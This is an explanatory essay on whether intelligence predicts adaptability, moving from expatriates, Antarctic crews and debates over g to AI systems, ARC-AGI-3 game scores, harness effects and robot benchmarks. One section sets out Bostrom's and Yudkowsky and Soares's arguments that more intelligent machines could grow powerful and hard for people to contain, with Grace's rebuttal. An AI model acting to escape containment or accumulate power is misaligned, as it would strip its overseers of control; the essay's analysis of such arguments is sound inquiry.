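Employees sent to work abroad face a much larger change than a new rule in a simulation. In 2005 Stefan Mol and colleagues combined 30 studies of these expatriates, with 4,046 people in total, to find out which traits predict good performance abroad. Extraverted, emotionally stable, agreeable and conscientious expatriates did better, as did those who were sensitive to other cultures or knew the local language. Openness again did not reliably predict performance. The personality traits predicted performance about as well abroad as they do among employees at home, so living in a foreign country did not seem to require an unusual personality.

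Conscientiousness helped these expatriates but hindered the students whose rules changed. One difference is that an expatriate still has familiar work to do. An engineer who moves from Rotterdam to Jakarta has to learn new manners and perhaps a new language, but the principles of bridge design are the same, so careful habits remain useful.

Researchers have studied intelligence in expatriates much less often than personality. In 2011, Thomas Rockstuhl and colleagues measured it in 126 Swiss military officers who led people both at home and across borders. More intelligent officers were more effective leaders in both settings. Emotional intelligence, the ability to understand and manage feelings, was a better predictor of effectiveness at home, and "cultural intelligence", the ability to deal with people from other cultures, was a better predictor abroad. This suggests that general ability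 helps in many settings, but the skills that matter most in each can be narrower.

Purnima Bhaskar-Shrinivas and colleagues combined 66 studies of 8,474 expatriates in 2005 and found that people also adjusted much better if their husband or wife had adjusted. A very intelligent manager may still go home early because her husband cannot find work or friends. These studies measured how comfortable people felt and how well they worked. Neither measure shows whether someone could survive in a new habitat, because most expatriates can buy food, see a doctor and fly home.

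### A winter in Antarctica

Antarctic stations are closer to an extreme habitat, although their supplies come from elsewhere. The staff spend months in darkness with the same few people and usually cannot leave until spring. In 2000 Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues published an analysis of 657 American men who had spent a winter there between 1963 and 1974. During screening, the men had completed questionnaires about their background, personality and relationships. The researchers compared the answers with ratings by colleagues and supervisors, the men's choices of ideal companions for another winter, and reports of depression.

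Men did better on more than one of these measures if they were emotionally stable, less extraverted, less conscientious or less in need of affection from others. Extraversion helps expatriates make friends in a new city, but it was a disadvantage in a hut with nobody new to meet. Conscientious men may have suffered because they could not keep everything in order when equipment broke and supplies could not arrive.

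Background, personality, relationship and station factors together explained only 9% to 17% of the variation in each measure. The Navy had screened the men before they went, which would have removed many unsuitable candidates and weakened the correlations among those who remained. The analysis did not include an intelligence test as a predictor, so it cannot show whether ability mattered more or less than personality.

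Extraversion and conscientiousness both helped in one unfamiliar setting and hurt in the other when expatriates are compared with people in Antarctica, so neither trait makes a person adaptable everywhere. Emotional stability seems more widely useful, since it helped at work, abroad and in Antarctica. Ability predicted performance in the simulation experiments, in ordinary jobs and among the Swiss officers, so it may be as widely useful, but nobody has tested it across such an extreme range of environments.

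### From differences among people to differences among species

All the participants in these studies were human. The results may help explain why humans live in more places than other apes, but that depends on how differences in test scores relate to the evolution of intelligence.

The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa argued in 2004 that general intelligence evolved to deal with new problems. Our ancestors had to find mates, recognise faces and detect cheats in every generation, so natural selection could produce a mechanism for each task. But it could not prepare them in this way for rare emergencies, such as lightning setting fire to a tree beside the camp. People who could reason their way out of them were more likely to survive. Kanazawa equated this reasoning ability with *g* and predicted that people who scored higher on it would do better at evolutionarily new problems but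 not at old ones.

If Kanazawa were right, the purpose of intelligence would be to cope with novelty, and studies of high and low scorers would help explain the human range. Cosmides and Tooby's "improvisational intelligence" is a similar idea, but they mean a capacity that all normal humans share, while Kanazawa tied his version to a measure of how people differ.

Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan objected in 2006 that *g* is not an adaptation. An adaptation is a feature that natural selection has built into the members of a species, such as lungs, whereas *g* describes how people differ. A doctor can rank people by lung capacity, but the ranking is not an organ. Similarly, statistical evidence for *g* among people does not show that each person has a single mechanism for general intelligence.

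The objection refutes the inference from *g* to an evolved mechanism, but it does not show that reasoning failed to help our ancestors or that it evolved for some other purpose. Kanazawa could restate his claim as one about a capacity that everyone shares, but then comparing high and low scorers would no longer test it directly.

Evidence also counts against his prediction about old and new problems. In 2011 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues gave 112 people 70 logic puzzles. In each, they had to choose which cards to turn over to check whether someone had broken a rule. Some puzzles concerned social bargains or precautions against danger, which our ancestors would have had to think about, and others used arbitrary rules. People found the social and safety puzzles easier, as many evolutionary psychologists would expect. But those who did well on one kind also tended to do well on the others,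 and people with higher *g* tended to be more accurate across the puzzles. Intelligence therefore seems to help with familiar kinds of problem as well as new ones.

A weak correlation between intelligence and adaptability among people does not show that intelligence was unimportant for the species. Suppose every healthy adult can learn to keep a fire going, and no chimpanzee can. Test scores would not predict which adults can learn to do it, because they all can, but the difference in reasoning between humans and chimpanzees might be the whole reason only humans can. This resembles range restriction among employees but is more extreme, because the formula used to estimate the correlation among job applicants assumes that the same straight-line relationship holds outside the range studied, and that relationship could change completely between two species.

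A strong correlation would not settle whether greater intelligence makes agents more adaptable either. Even if the most intelligent students always did best under new rules, their success would still depend partly on things all the students share, such as language, years of schooling and a habit of following an experimenter's instructions. A chimpanzee has none of these, so its failure at the same task could not be attributed to weaker reasoning alone.

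## Do more capable AI systems adapt to more environments?

Writers on the dangers of AI often apply the argument from human range to machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. He thinks a modest advantage in general intelligence led humans to develop language, technology and complex societies, and that the advantage grew as each generation built on the last. If machines became more intelligent than people, they could become very powerful, and our fate might depend on them as the fate of gorillas now depends on us.

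Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call intelligence humanity's special power and divide it into predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. Humans can do both in far more kinds of situations than other animals can, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why machines should stop at the human level.

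Both books are about power, but their arguments depend on adaptability. A machine that could work out what to do anywhere would be much harder for people to contain than one that could cope only with situations its makers had planned for.

### A genius in the Stone Age

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that human success doesn't come from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence, mostly other people's, produced much of what Bob enjoys, and he also benefits from banks, the internet and a huge number of strangers who cooperate with him.

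This is close to the cultural niche view, and Grace applies it to machines. We should expect an AI system with the intelligence of one human and nothing else to do about as well as Alice. If it were twice as clever as any person, it could earn a larger share of existing technology, but it would not have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

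Grace's examples are most convincing for machines only somewhat more intelligent than people. Von Neumann had the same kind of brain as his colleagues, so his contribution is weak evidence about a machine as far above him in intelligence as he was above a chimpanzee.

Grace concedes that AI systems may avoid Alice's problem, since they can read much of what people have written. Her best guess is that they would absorb information and coordinate better than humans do. Bostrom listed similar advantages in 2014. A developer can copy a program quickly, whereas raising and educating a person takes about two decades, and digital minds might share memories directly. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the computers that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, which would make them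 more like a rival society than a single newcomer.

Exact copying would prevent the gradual loss of skills that Henrich's model predicts for small groups, but identical copies would lack the variation that lets a group improve. Copies of today's language models also don't automatically share what they learn. If one works out the rules of a game, the others don't have that information until someone gives them its notes or trains them on those notes.

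Some of what people inherit may also be hard to get from text. Grace points out that people pick up habits by living with others, and that a factory contains knowledge its owner may be unable to write down. What people can do also depends on their rights, their money and whether others trust them. An AI system may do excellent work without gaining much power if its owners keep everything it earns.

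Soares replied to Grace on Twitter that some extraordinary powers are limited only by thinking. His example was the ribosome, the structure in a cell that assembles proteins, which shows that tiny, precise factories are possible. A better thinker might be able to design new ones, but the example doesn't establish how much of the missing knowledge could come from thought rather than slow experiments. One reader who rejected this part of Grace's case still accepted that a mind a thousand times faster than a person's might fail to rebuild modern technology from the Stone Age in 30 years because of the amount of physical work involved.

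In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human biology has changed little since prehistoric times, yet people can now alter the climate because they have far more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a more capable AI system need not be much more powerful, since people can limit what it controls. This is a good reason to distinguish capability from power, but the two may still increase together. For example, a company that buys a capable system to run its warehouse has a reason to give it control of the warehouse.

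### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, tests how AI systems cope with unfamiliar situations. In its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids before and after a change and has to infer the rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, instead uses turn-based games in which the player isn't told the rules or the goal.

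According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games has to explore, build a model of how the game works, choose a goal, and plan how to reach it. In one maze-like game, the player has to find a way through, deal with guards, and avoid moving patrols. The games require only basic knowledge that people everywhere share.

The score mainly measures how much experience an agent needs before it can succeed. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The scoring rule at launch divided this baseline by the AI system's number of actions and squared the result. If people needed 20 actions, a system that needed 40 would score 25% on that level, and one that needed 200 would score 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed or that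 it succeeded only after many actions.

People have solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. Scores then rose quickly. The later Standard figures in the table, for Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

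| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March, rescored in April | 0.50% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.16% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
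| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores but not the harnesses used. It is too far above the model's Standard score to have come from the Standard setup.

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

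### The same model with a better memory

A language model does not remember earlier requests unless other software shows it what happened before. The software that connects a model to a task is called a harness. In ARC-AGI-3, the harness shows the model the current state of the game, sends the model's chosen action back to the game, and controls how much of its own history the model can see.

The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier conversation when it gets too long. This difference explains how Astra could score 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in the other.

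OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older parts of the record instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

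A person can have a similar problem. In 1953, surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of new events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Someone in his position could reason well about each move of an unfamiliar game without ever learning the game.

The harness made about as much difference as several months of progress in models. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 32.5 points more than Claude Opus 5 had in July, and the adapter added another 37 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

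But the adapter contains no solutions to the games. It only helps a model use what the model has already worked out, and a weaker model has less to use. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it similar help, though on the public games rather than the hidden ones. A high score therefore seems to need both a good model and a good memory, so no fixed share of it can be credited to the model alone.

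The adapter score is more informative for a company deciding whether to use Astra, because the adapter resembles how people normally run the model. The Standard score is meant for comparing models from different companies, but even a shared setup may suit some models better than others. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older kind of interface that lacked features that Claude's interface had. If it did, part of Claude Opus 5's lead in July came from the interface.

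Tools complicate the comparison further. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and it built a small set of programs for each game. For the maze-like game, it wrote programs for finding routes, for combat and patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so Astra's result measures the agent together with its equipment.

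### Does general capability explain the scores?

If more capable models adapt better, ARC-AGI-3 scores should rise with a separate measure of general capability. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests. It uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so readers can compare models that took different tests. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

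Both measures rose, but ARC-AGI-3 scores rose more suddenly. The best score on Epoch's index has increased by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points every six months. The best Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50% to 62.7% over roughly six months in 2026. Steady improvement could still have caused this jump. If a model plays almost as efficiently as a person once it understands a game, a small gain in understanding could raise its score from near zero to a high level.

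Models with similar scores on one ARC test can differ greatly on another. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 92.5%, 90.4% and 89.2% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.16%, while The Decoder reports about 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models. The model with the highest score on the puzzles had the lowest on the games, though differences in memory may explain some of this.

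We can't tell from a few successive models whether general capability caused their scores to rise. Newer models tend to have more computing power, more training data and more practice at long tasks, and their developers tend to know more about the tests the models will face. Any of these changes could account for the higher scores.

Developers also had good reasons to prepare for ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published results on the foundation's earlier tests during 2025. ARC Prize publicly released 25 of the new games and kept others hidden for scoring. The hidden games prevent a model from succeeding by memorising solutions, but a developer could still make thousands of similar games and train a model on them. That training would make the model better at unfamiliar small puzzle games, but not necessarily at running a farm.

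Specialised systems can score highly without broad ability. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, networks with just 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, performed competitively on the earlier puzzles without any general training beforehand. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a team in the foundation's 2026 contest, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that can run offline. This is higher than GPT-6 Astra's Standard score, but the contest used different conditions. Some contestants built on general-purpose language models, so the best entries were not necessarily all narrow.

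There is also some evidence of wider learning. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but that data probably included a great deal about the original *Slay the Spire*.

A better experiment would train copies of one model in different ways. One copy could practise puzzle games, another could study a wide range of unrelated subjects, and a third could get no extra training. Researchers would then use the same harness to test all the copies in kinds of environment that none of the developers had known about. If the broadly trained copy did best across these environments, that would be much stronger evidence that general capability brings adaptability.

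### Is there a *g* factor for machines?

Researchers have applied factor analysis to AI models' test scores, as psychologists do to people's. In 2023 David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and reported that a single factor explained 85% of the differences in their scores, about twice the typical figure for human *g*. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a general factor, among 591 models that had taken 12 tests. They cautioned that it might represent achievement (what the models had learned in training) rather than intelligence.

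The general factor is so large partly because the models are so unequal. Suppose a school gave the same tests to everyone from age four to eighteen. The older pupils would do better at spelling, arithmetic and geography, so one factor would explain most of the differences, but it would largely reflect age. An AI leaderboard likewise includes small models with little training alongside much larger ones, so a strong general factor across all of them does not show that the best models differ mainly in general ability.

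Other analyses have found more than one dimension of capability. Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks in 2023 and identified separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found one main dimension of general capability and a second that distinguished models that were good at long tasks with tools but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. He called the second dimension "Claudiness" because Claude models had this profile. Models with similar overall capability scores could therefore differ in ways that matter when they have to act in an unfamiliar environment.

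These studies mostly used computer-based tests, which cannot show whether a model that scores well on all of them would also do well controlling a robot.

### Robots and laundry

In November 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on ten household and industrial tasks by having them write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for later. The company then changed the room layouts, the lighting and other details.

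All nine models got full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put only five dishes in the rack. The main difficulty was grasping. Whenever a robot managed to move a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 points out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and Gemini 4 Argon 45.5, although both had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. The newest models did best, so general progress may also help with robots, but near-perfect scores in the ARC-AGI-3 games did not guarantee high scores in the kitchen.

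The software around the model also mattered. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which a group called Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts. Robocurve then let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, and it succeeded in 10 out of 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

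In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had robots use a model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that were not in the model's training data. The robots did better as the company trained the model on data from more places. With about 100 training environments, they did nearly as well as robots whose model had trained on data from the test home itself. The robots sometimes failed, and the homes were similar in many ways, but this is better evidence of physical adaptability than results from any video game. It also suggests that adaptability depends on the variety of a system's experience as well as how well it reasons.

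PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This shows impressive skill, but it would show adaptability only if the parts or the lines were new to the robot.

### From a game to a physical place

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands as real tasks, because both involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Success in the games shows that a system can discover rules by acting and then use them to reach a goal, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also needs to do.

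But the robot also has to see a glass under poor light, judge how hard to grip it and stop if it slips. In an ARC game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, whereas a robot's hand may miss. A player can also experiment freely, because a mistake wastes only a few moves. When Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish to its simulation and warned the nine models that it was fragile, seven broke it at least once. ARC Prize says that its games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and that a perfect score would not prove that a system has general intelligence.

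An AI system that moves from one game to another stays in the same physical environment. Astra played all of its games from data centres, where people supplied its electricity, cooled its processors and replaced faulty parts. Like the crew of an Antarctic station, it could do varied and difficult work only while others kept its surroundings suitable. Learning more games would not necessarily enable a system to maintain the equipment it runs on.
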